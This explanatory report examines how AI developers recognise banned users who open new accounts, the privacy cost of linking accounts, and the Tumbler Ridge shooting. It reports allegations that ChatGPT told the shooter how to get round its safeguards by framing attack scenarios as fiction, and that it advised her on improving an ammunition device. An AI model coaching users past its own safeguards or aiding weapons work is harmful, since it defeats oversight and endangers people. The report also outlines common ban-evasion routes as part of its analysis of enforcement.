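# Detecting Banned Users Who Return to AI Services, and What It Costs User Anonymity

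## How AI developers ban users, and how anonymous those users are

AI developers are companies that train AI models and offer them to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. They set rules on what people may do with their models. A developer that finds someone breaking its rules can close that person's account, but the person can often sign up again with a different email address. Returning under a new account after a ban is called ban evasion.

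Detecting banned users who return depends on account linking, or inferring that the same person or group controls two or more accounts. The evidence can come from devices, payments, networks, habits of use, writing style or identity documents. Collecting it weakens the anonymity of every user, including those who have never broken a rule.

### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April statement about violent uses of ChatGPT, describes the company's enforcement process from detection to referral to the police. OpenAI first uses automated tools, including classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal ones. These systems analyse behaviour as well as content, because a message that looks harmless alone can form part of a worrying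 pattern across several conversations. A banned person who opens a new account starts with an empty history, so the pattern has to build up again unless OpenAI links the two accounts.

Trained staff then read the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. They can find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. OpenAI restricts what these reviewers can see and requires them to keep it confidential.

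A warning sometimes comes before a ban. OpenAI warns users over prohibited content and attempts to get around its safety filters. Anthropic does much the same, and for customers who connect their own software to its models through its API (application programming interface), it bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account. Users cannot count on a warning. OpenAI gives them only for certain violations, and although Anthropic added warnings to its formal list of possible measures in its November 2026 rules, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, it kept the right to suspend users without warning them first.

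Once OpenAI decides that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to cut off access immediately. This may include disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts, and trying to detect and stop new ones. OpenAI therefore already treats account linking as part of enforcement, although it did not describe its methods in the April statement.

Users can lose their accounts for reasons other than misuse. Anthropic also bans people who sign up from countries it does not serve. OpenAI may deactivate accounts whose owners share them improperly or fail to complete an identity or age check, and it may temporarily suspend an account it believes an intruder has taken over. Users in Italy have 60 days to verify their age before OpenAI disables their accounts. Any group of banned users will therefore include many people who pose no danger.

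Both companies accept appeals. Anthropic requires users to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, while OpenAI asks for the account's user ID and organisation ID. Anthropic also lets banned users delete their accounts and, with some restrictions, export their data.

Referral to the police is rare. OpenAI reserves in-depth investigations for a limited subset of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and it notifies law enforcement when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company says its criteria are flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat.

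Anthropic reported in its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or about 7,900 a day (Anthropic, 2026). At that volume, staff probably cannot read each case at length. Users filed 52,000 appeals in the same months, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

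These figures are a poor measure of danger. They count accounts, so one person who opens fifty accounts and loses them all adds fifty to the total. The latest figure also covers breaches of the terms of service and of regional limits, while Anthropic's earlier descriptions mentioned only its Usage Policy, so some of the apparent rise may come from that difference. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Even so, a developer evidently studies only a very small fraction of its banned users closely. The ban totals also don't show how many of the accounts belonged to people returning from an earlier ban.

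### Rules on opening a new account

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids users from getting round a ban by creating a new account or using another existing one. It also forbids giving access to a person or entity that Anthropic has previously banned, so a friend who lends a login to a banned user breaks the rules too. The policy prohibits multiple accounts where the purpose is to avoid detection, get round the product's guardrails or spread violating requests across them. This does not cover someone who keeps one account for work and another for private questions.

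OpenAI has no equivalent clause in its general rules for individual users. It revised its *Usage policies* (2026) with effect from 20 November, but the changes concerned other subjects, including the training of rival models, the protection of minors and services that resell access. The policies contain a general ban on circumventing safeguards, and people who break or circumvent the rules may lose access. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, require users to register with accurate information and forbid them to share their account or bypass restrictions on the service. ConductAtlas found the same text still in place on 21 October.

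A banned user who signs up again probably breaches one of these provisions, especially by registering under a false name. The missing clause hardly limits OpenAI, because the terms also let it suspend anyone whose use could cause risk or harm. The omission matters more to users, because someone who lost an account for missing a verification deadline cannot easily tell from these documents whether opening a new one is allowed.

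Google can impose a much heavier penalty. People who severely or repeatedly violate its generative AI rules may lose their whole Google Account, according to wording that ConductAtlas quotes. For many, that would include their email and stored files. This gives users a stronger reason to obey the rules, but it also makes a mistaken ban far more harmful.

### Three kinds of anonymity

Whether a developer can recognise a returning user depends on what it knows about its users, and "anonymous" can describe several different situations.

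A user is anonymous to the public if outsiders cannot find out who wrote their prompts. Most chatbot users have this anonymity by default, because private conversations do not appear under a public profile. They can lose it through a data leak, a legal demand or a referral to the police.

A user is anonymous to the developer if the company does not know the user's legal identity. In practice, many users are at most pseudonymous, meaning that they use a stable account not tied to their legal identity, such as one registered to an email address without a real name in it. The developer can follow everything that happens on the account but may not know whose it is.

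Unlinkability means that an observer, in this case the developer, cannot tell whether two accounts or sessions belong to the same person. A user can lose unlinkability and still be pseudonymous. If someone opens two accounts under invented names on one laptop, the developer may work out that they share an owner without learning who that is. The developer only needs to link the accounts to enforce a ban. But linking can also reduce privacy further, because a real name on either account then identifies the owner of both.

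How much of each kind of anonymity a user has depends heavily on how they reach the model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* illustrates what a developer collects. At sign-up, Anthropic took identifiers such as a name, email address and phone number. It then recorded prompts and answers, access times, device type, browser, time zone, internet provider and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), from which it derived a location. It also collected "probabilistic identifiers", which single out a likely device or person from a combination of traits. According to ConductAtlas, the version in force since July 2026 adds verification data, which in some contexts includes a template of the user's facial geometry. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that the July changes apply only to consumer accounts.

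| Route to the model | What the developer usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | Email address, often a phone number, conversations, device and network data, times of use | Proof of the user's legal name |
| Paid account | The same, plus billing details | Card details, if the user pays through an app store |
| API customer | The customer's account and billing records, and the requests its software sends | The identity of the customer's own users |
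| Third-party cloud platform | Whatever the cloud company passes on under its contract with the developer | Often the customer's account and payment records, and the identity of end users |

Paying reduces an ordinary user's anonymity the most, because a bank has normally checked who holds the card. Subscriptions bought through an app store are an exception, because under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) the subscriber pays the store rather than Anthropic.

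A developer knows much less about people who use its model through an API customer's product. If a company builds a tutoring app on Claude, for example, that company controls the students' personal data, and Anthropic processes their requests on its behalf. A student who misuses the app may look to Anthropic like one stream of text among thousands on the same API account. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to these end users, and to people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, but it may have no direct way to ban one of them. It can act against the business customer, or rely on that customer or the cloud provider to find the person.

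### Who comes back

Banned users who return differ in what they want and how hard they will try, so a method that stops one may be useless against another.

People worry most about someone acting alone who may be planning violence. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. Such a person may have no skill at concealment and may well return on the same phone. Unskilled users can still be dangerous. Among the 832 cyber cases, Anthropic found that the least skilled actors used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because the model could do much of the technical work for them.

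Organised groups have more resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which involved suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions. Anthropic reports that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to operate networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A group that can do this would probably have little trouble getting a replacement Claude account.

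Resellers return to make money. They obtain accounts and sell access to other people, some of whom may be banned themselves or live in countries the developer does not serve. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and OpenAI requires prior approval from businesses that give third parties direct access to its models. For a reseller with many accounts, losing one is a business expense, and the developer may know nothing about the customers who used that account.

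Some banned users believe the developer made a mistake and only want the service back. In February 2026 PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, collected complaints from subscribers paying $200 a month for Claude who said that Anthropic had banned them without warning. One said they lost access just after renewing for 12 months, and that all they had done was build a usage tracker with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These are the users' own versions of events, and Anthropic may have had reasons they left out. The campaign site No AI Lockout calls for locked-out users to be given real reviews and real reasons. A user who opens a new account because they think their ban was a mistake is still evading it, as a criminal would be, and may look much the same to an automated system.

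Enforcement is weak in all of these cases because a ban applies to an account, while the risk comes from a person. One person can hold several accounts, so closing one may remove very little risk. Several people can also use one account, as happens with API customers and resellers, so closing it may cut off people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's help page has a separate procedure for users in good standing whose organisation the company has put on hold.

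To ban a person rather than just an account, a developer has to keep some record of the people it has banned and compare new accounts with it. It has to check every new account because it cannot know in advance which ones belong to returning users. Getting better at recognizing returning users also makes a mistaken ban more harmful, because someone who could otherwise have quietly opened a new account can then return only by winning an appeal.

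## The Tumbler Ridge case: a banned user who opened a second account

Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed her first. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it failed to detect her. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in a shooting. OpenAI has since promised to improve its detection of returning users, and it faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting.

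### From the ban to the shooting

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. One of the families suing the company says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

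According to the US magazine Mother Jones (2026), a group of OpenAI staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

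Eight months later Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI says it did not discover the second account until the attacker's name became public after the shooting. It then gave the account to the police.

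### What OpenAI promised

On 26 February O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. She said OpenAI had a system that sought to identify people who had lost an account for breaking its policy on violent activities and then tried to create another. Van Rootselaar was therefore the kind of user the system was supposed to catch.

O'Leary did not explain why the system failed. It may have found nothing in common between the two accounts, found a resemblance too weak to act on, or never examined the new account. The remedy depends on which happened. If OpenAI lacked the right data, it would have to collect more about its users. If its threshold for acting was too high, lowering it would catch more innocent people.

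In the letter, OpenAI promised to strengthen its detection systems "to better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards" and to prioritise the highest-risk offenders. It also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence, and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. O'Leary added that under its newer referral rules, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

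Solomon replied that OpenAI had given no detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, Global News reported. By March, he said the company had promised a report on its new protocols, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. He had also asked OpenAI to review earlier suspicious cases, but Engadget could not determine whether it had agreed.

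OpenAI has disclosed little since then about how it detects returning users. Its April statement on community safety did not say how many it catches. On 30 October it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it did not break the number down. It is therefore unclear how many of the referrals, if any, involved returning users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI also gave no baseline for comparison. The company plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

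Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether OpenAI would catch the same person now. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### The lawsuits

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot in the head and neck, sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that Van Rootselaar was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack, Fortune (2026) reported. In April they replaced that suit with one of seven that victims' families filed in federal court in San Francisco.

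The families accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of negligence, of selling a dangerous product and of aiding and abetting the shooting. They also say that OpenAI invited the attacker back. Their evidence, as described in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), is an OpenAI help article about deactivated accounts. The Gebala family says the article told users that they could register again immediately with another email address, or with a sub-address if they had no other. (A sub-address adds a tag to an existing address and delivers to the same inbox.)

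If the family quotes the article correctly, OpenAI was explaining how to open a new account while running a system to stop some people from doing so. OpenAI may have written the advice for users who had lost their accounts for harmless reasons, but someone banned over violent conversations could have read it and reasonably concluded that the ban had little practical effect. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on specific allegations in the suit, but said the company had a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards.

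Another 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. They also alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, had overruled the safety staff who wanted to tell the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him and that political and public relations concerns played no role.

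British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month the province sued too, over the company's failure to notify the authorities, Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The local school district is also a plaintiff.

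On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 cases. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, describes the main arguments on each side:

- **Duty to warn.** One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, and that it had no duty to warn the police.
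- **Free speech.** OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The families' case is largely about the company's own conduct: how it designed ChatGPT and what it did after its staff saw the danger.
- **Location.** OpenAI had earlier argued that British Columbia was the better place to hear the cases. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some families with very little compensation.

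None of these defences depends on whether OpenAI could have caught the second account, so the court could decide the motion without examining the company's detection system.

OpenAI also tried to keep the attacker's chat records sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely refused on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, and noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She ordered the release of the records on 8 December, except for conversations about making explosives and other weapons.

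### Searching with a name and without one

OpenAI has not said how it found the second account, but the timing suggests that staff searched for the attacker's name. Such a search starts with one person whom staff already have reason to investigate. They can search account and billing details for the name, rule out namesakes by age or location, and review the remaining accounts. They have time to look into weak leads because there are only a few.

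Before the shooting, OpenAI had no name to search for, so it would have had to compare new accounts with all the accounts it had banned. A developer with a million banned accounts and a million new ones would have a trillion pairs to compare. A test that wrongly matched only one pair in a billion would still produce about 1,000 false matches.

This is much easier if the developer concentrates on the highest-risk offenders, as OpenAI has promised to do. If the developer compared the same million new accounts with only 1,000 people it had banned over violence, the same test would produce about one false match. But the developer has to choose those 1,000 people correctly when it bans them. In June 2025 OpenAI decided that Van Rootselaar did not meet its threshold for a police referral, so a list limited to referred users would have left her out. The list would also have to include people who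 worry the developer, but not enough for it to report them.

It is also unclear what the two accounts had in common. If she used her real name on both, OpenAI could have compared the names in advance, and hers is unusual enough that a match would have been evidence that both accounts were hers. If she followed the advice about sub-addresses, removing the tag would have revealed the same email address. She may have kept the same phone, laptop or internet connection. If she used a false name, a new email address and a different device, OpenAI would have had little to compare except how she used ChatGPT.

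Timing might have helped to narrow the search, though only in combination with other evidence. The families say she created the new account quickly after losing the old one, Futurism reported, but many unconnected people also sign up in the days after any ban.

### What was in the second account

In April, the public did not know what the second account contained or when she had used it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) was analysing the account, and OpenAI declined to answer Mother Jones' questions about it.

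In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave this advice after her original account was banned. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) also describes the advice as help in avoiding another ban. If this timing is right, the conversation probably took place on the second account.

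In November the magazine reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on how to improve it. The Canadian Press did not specify which account she used for that exchange.

Mother Jones relied on unnamed sources for the November article, and The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources for the September one. Corley's ruling is firmer evidence that the records are alarming, because the conversations she is withholding involve "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons. But the records may cover both accounts. The second account seems likely to have contained alarming material, but this is not yet established.

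How much account linking would have helped depends on what she wrote on the second account. If she discussed an attack openly, OpenAI's ordinary monitoring had a chance to catch her without knowing who she was. If she disguised her questions as fiction, reviewers might well have taken her for a novelist. Knowing that OpenAI had already banned the same person over gun violence would then have changed how they read the conversations. That possibility is probably the case's best argument for account linking.

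### Whether an earlier link would have helped

If OpenAI had matched the accounts in the autumn of 2025 and automatically closed the second one, Van Rootselaar could have opened a third or used another company's chatbot. Threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that attackers often get past technology companies' restrictions and continue refining their plans. Closing the account would not have alerted anyone in Tumbler Ridge that she was dangerous, but if, as the families allege, ChatGPT deepened her fixation on violence, even a short interruption might have done some good.

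Human review of a match could have done more, because reviewers would have seen the June conversations, the ban and her later messages together, and her return would have been a sign of persistence. The reviewers might still have decided against calling the police, as OpenAI's leaders did in June.

OpenAI might have referred Van Rootselaar based on the old conversations alone if its new referral criteria were already in force when it linked the two accounts. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", and that it would now report the June account. O'Leary did not say exactly when the new criteria took effect.

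Linking the accounts earlier would therefore mainly have given OpenAI a second chance to contact the police. Its first chance came in June 2025, when it had the flagged conversations and did not need to link any accounts. Even if OpenAI had contacted the police, they would have had to find her and have grounds to intervene. One case with this many unknowns is weak evidence for checking every user.

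## Linking accounts by device, payment, phone and network

Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI had no name to search for. A developer in that position has to look for what a new account shares with a banned one. Someone who signs up again may use the same phone number, bank card, laptop or home internet connection. None of these proves that two accounts have the same owner, because people share them and replace them. The strength of a match as evidence depends mainly on how many other people could have produced it.

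### Email addresses and phone numbers

An email address normally leads to one inbox, and many people keep theirs for years. Two accounts with the same address are therefore strong evidence of a single user, although some families and small firms share one. Developers will seldom see such a match, because a new address is free and takes minutes to set up. OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* suggests using a new address to people who have deleted an account and don't want to wait 30 days, but it gives separate instructions to people whose accounts OpenAI deactivated.

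Some accounts have no email address. According to OpenAI's *Phone only signups*, new users in 13 countries, including the United States, India and Germany, can register with just a phone number. They need to verify an email address only if they want a paid plan.

A phone number takes more effort to replace, because the user usually has to buy a SIM card or a new plan. People often keep the same one for years. Under Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, every new Claude user must receive a code by text message, and one number can verify at most three accounts. Anthropic rejects landlines and internet-based numbers, which are often cheaper to buy in bulk than mobile numbers.

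OpenAI asks for a phone number less often. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people generally don't need one to use ChatGPT, but they do need one to create their first API key and sometimes to open Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in the desktop app. Many ChatGPT accounts therefore probably have no phone number to compare.

OpenAI also allows three verifications per phone number, but its help pages conflict on how deleting an account affects that limit. *How many times can I use the same phone number* says that OpenAI removes a deleted account's number from its system after 30 days, with some exceptions, and that the person may then sign up with it again. OpenAI's page on deleted accounts says that deletion does not reset the limit.

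The 30-day rule does not cover accounts that OpenAI disabled for breaking its terms or policies. OpenAI gives no time limit for keeping the phone numbers from those accounts, which it would need to recognise a banned user who signs up again with the same number.

A limit of three verifications per phone number does little by itself to stop a banned user from returning, since they may have two verifications left. To block them, the developer has to compare the number with those on its banned accounts. Anthropic says it uses phone numbers only for account verification, but it is unclear whether verification includes this comparison.

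Phone companies also reassign old numbers, so a new customer's number may already be linked to a stranger's accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that someone who has opened only two accounts can therefore get an error about too many signups. The only remedies it offers are contacting support or waiting for a system update, which it had planned for 2025. People can also reach the limit through ordinary use. In *Unable to use API, phone number reached max uses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user could not create an API key for work because their number had reached the limit, although their employer had already paid.

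### Payment cards and app stores

A payment card has a unique number and usually lasts several years. Developers can compare cards without storing the full numbers, because payment processors can supply a code that is the same each time a card is used. Two strangers' codes will almost never match by chance. But parents pay for their children and employers pay for whole teams, so a match is much better evidence that two accounts have the same payer than that they have the same user.

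An app store account can serve a similar purpose for people who subscribe through the store. OpenAI says that an Apple Account used for a ChatGPT subscription stays associated with the original ChatGPT account. If the customer later tries to subscribe from a different ChatGPT account, the purchase can fail even after the first subscription has expired. Google Play customers can have the same problem. OpenAI treats this as a billing matter and suggests buying on the web instead, but the record connects the two ChatGPT accounts and may outlast the payment card.

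Around 2 November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts people can have on one card or device, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The limit covers Go, Plus and Pro subscriptions, and users who exceed it see the message "Device limit reached". Some users blamed the new limits for a wave of account closures on 8 November, but the site describes this as speculation.

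OpenAI has not published the thresholds, as the German IT company ctsd notes in its analysis *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026). *Account, login and billing*, an index of OpenAI's help articles, has no entry devoted to either limit. ctsd reports that signing out of an account does not free up a place, which would mean that OpenAI keeps a record of which accounts have used a device. It also says that OpenAI recognises devices by fingerprinting, but gives no source for this.

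ctsd thinks the limits are meant to push people who combine several cheap subscriptions onto more expensive plans. It expects them to affect advertising agencies that pay for several staff accounts with one card, and small education providers whose teachers bought subscriptions informally. Whatever the motive, OpenAI now has to count the paid accounts on each card and device. It could use the same records to see when one of those accounts belongs to a banned user.

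### Devices and networks

Developers can recognise a device by storing an identifier on it, such as a cookie in the browser, and reading it back on the next visit. The identifier singles out one browser or app exactly, but users can often remove it by clearing their data. Developers can also compute a device fingerprint from traits such as the browser version, graphics hardware, screen size, fonts, language and time zone. Users can't delete a fingerprint this way because it isn't stored on the device.

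Fingerprints change as people update their software, so they link accounts opened a few days apart more reliably than accounts opened a year apart. A desktop computer with unusual fonts and hardware may have a unique fingerprint, but thousands of people who own the same model of phone and use the same settings may share one. Identical laptops bought by an employer are also hard to tell apart.

OpenAI shows users a little of what it records about devices. According to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*, a user's list of sessions may include the device or browser, approximate location, sign-in time and whether the device is trusted. OpenAI warns that these details can be incomplete.

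Even a perfect device match identifies only the device, not the person using it. Families share tablets, and hundreds of people may use the same library computer. One person may also have good reasons to use several accounts on one laptop. OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile* says that users can have more than two accounts and stay signed in to two at once. Two accounts on the same device are therefore not a sign of abuse unless OpenAI has banned one of them.

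An IP address is usually weaker evidence. People in the same household, and their guests, share the home connection's address. That address may last for months or change overnight, depending on the internet provider. Mobile operators and universities can put thousands of people behind one address. So can a VPN (virtual private network), which sends a user's traffic through another computer and hides their own address. Timing and the type of network therefore matter. Two accounts that use the same home connection on the same evening are far more likely to be related than two that use the same mobile address a month apart.

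Developers can also restrict access by network address before anyone logs in. OpenAI's help index includes an article for people whom Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, has blocked from the site. It lists VPNs, network location and temporary IP restrictions among the things to check. Someone who uses a VPN for ordinary privacy can be blocked this way without having broken a rule.

### Shared logins

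Sometimes two people use the same login. If a banned user borrows a friend's account, the developer may see the banned user's laptop on an account that someone else has had for years. Two accounts may also have the same recovery address. Overlaps like these are distinctive, and they last until someone changes the login details.

Couples and colleagues share logins for convenience. OpenAI forbids this, partly because having several users on an account increases the risk of policy violations. A developer that sees a second device on an account can't easily tell whether the owner lent the account to someone, sold access to it or bought a new phone.

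Stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model, make linking accounts even harder. Anthropic describes criminals who stole such keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear under the victim's account, so a developer that linked accounts through the key could connect the victim to the attacker.

### Combining the signals

The standard way to combine these signals comes from statistics. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) sets out how to decide whether records in two files describe the same person.

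Their method requires two probabilities for each signal. The first, *m*, is the chance that the signal matches if both accounts have the same owner. The second, *u*, is the chance that it matches if they have different owners. A match multiplies the odds of a shared owner by *m*/*u*, and a mismatch multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*).

Suppose a developer compares a new account with a banned one. Before it looks at any evidence, the odds that they have the same owner are 1 to 10 million. It then finds that the device fingerprints match and that both accounts have used the same network. With made-up but plausible values for *m* and *u*, the calculation goes like this:

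| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Factor (*m*/*u*) | Odds of a shared owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.0000001 |
| Device match | 0.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.0006 |
| Network match | 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 250 | 0.15 |

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which here is 0.15/1.15, or about 13%. The two matches multiplied the odds by 1.5 million, but about 87 of every 100 account pairs with this evidence would still belong to different people.

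To reach 99%, the developer would need another signal that multiplies the odds by 660. A payment card could do that. If 30% of returning users reused their card, and only one in a million pairs of different people shared one, a matching card would multiply the odds by 300,000.

A mismatch usually has much less effect. If the device fingerprints had differed, the odds would have fallen only to about 40% of their previous value, because four in ten returning users would have a different fingerprint anyway. Someone who changes their device, payment method, phone number and network is therefore hard to find, because the lack of a match hardly distinguishes them from a new customer.

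Fellegi and Sunter also used two thresholds. They linked pairs above the upper one, treated pairs below the lower one as non-links, and left those in between for a person to examine. A developer might reasonably send a pair at 13% to a reviewer, especially if the ban was for planning violence, but closing the new account automatically would be reckless.

The accuracy of the result depends on the values of *m* and *u*. A developer can estimate *u* fairly easily by taking random pairs of accounts, nearly all of which have different owners, and counting the matches. Estimating *m* is much harder because the developer can learn only from returning users it has already caught. Those users were probably careless, for example by keeping the same laptop, so the estimate will be too high for people who are trying to hide.

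### The household problem

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that for two accounts with different owners, a device match doesn't make a network match more likely. This is false in a household. A brother and sister who share a computer also share its internet connection, so once the developer knows about the computer, the network match adds almost no evidence that the accounts have the same owner.

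The resulting error can be large. Suppose that one in ten device matches between different people comes from a shared computer, and the rest are coincidences between similar machines. After a device match, the chance that two different people also match on network is then about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 500. The network match multiplies the odds of a shared owner by about 5 rather than 250, and the probability of a shared owner falls from 13% to about 0.3%.

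Adding the family's payment card would make the mistake worse, because the developer would be counting the same household a third time. The developer can partly avoid this error by measuring how often the signals match together and treating them as a single piece of evidence. It can also look for signals that differ between people who live together. The brother and sister probably have different phone numbers and may have different writing styles.

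### From pairs to clusters

One person may have opened many accounts, so developers also join linked pairs into clusters. The simplest rule puts two accounts in the same cluster whenever a chain of links connects them. For example, a banned user might open a second account with the same card but a new laptop, and later a third with that laptop and a new card. The first and third accounts share neither a card nor a laptop, but the second connects them. The developer can follow someone this way even if they replace every card and device, provided they do it gradually.

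The same rule can put strangers in the same cluster. If an agency pays for 12 staff accounts with one card, all 12 are linked. One employee also logs in on the family computer, which adds her husband and son. Her son uses a computer at school, which adds his classmates. If the developer has banned one of those classmates, the agency's staff now share a cluster with a banned user they have never met.

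Clusters can grow suddenly. In a network where links form at random, clusters stay small until accounts average more than one link each, when a single giant cluster begins to absorb a growing share of all accounts. With 10 million accounts, a false-match rate of one in 10 million pairs is enough to reach that point. This is only a rough guide, because real false links are concentrated in homes and workplaces, but it shows why a developer can't judge its clusters by the accuracy of individual pairs.

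Developers can limit the damage by ignoring anything that too many accounts share, such as a library computer or a VPN address. They can also require a new account to match several members of a cluster before adding it. Both rules will miss some returning users, particularly those who replaced their devices and cards one at a time. Stricter rules make sense if the developer intends to close every account in a cluster, but looser ones may be acceptable if it only uses clusters to choose cases for review.

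### Proxy networks

Clusters are most useful against organised groups, whose individual accounts may look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

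Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it, so the returning user in this case was a business.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same groups on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent coordinated traffic. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder for Anthropic to link them.

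Anthropic says that besides linking accounts, it used request data to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. These people had used Claude through a reseller, behind thousands of false accounts, but their activity could still be linked across accounts and traced to them.

By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs of distillation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, about what one might expect from an ordinary chatbot user, so Anthropic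 would have had little chance of noticing the operation from the volume on any one account.

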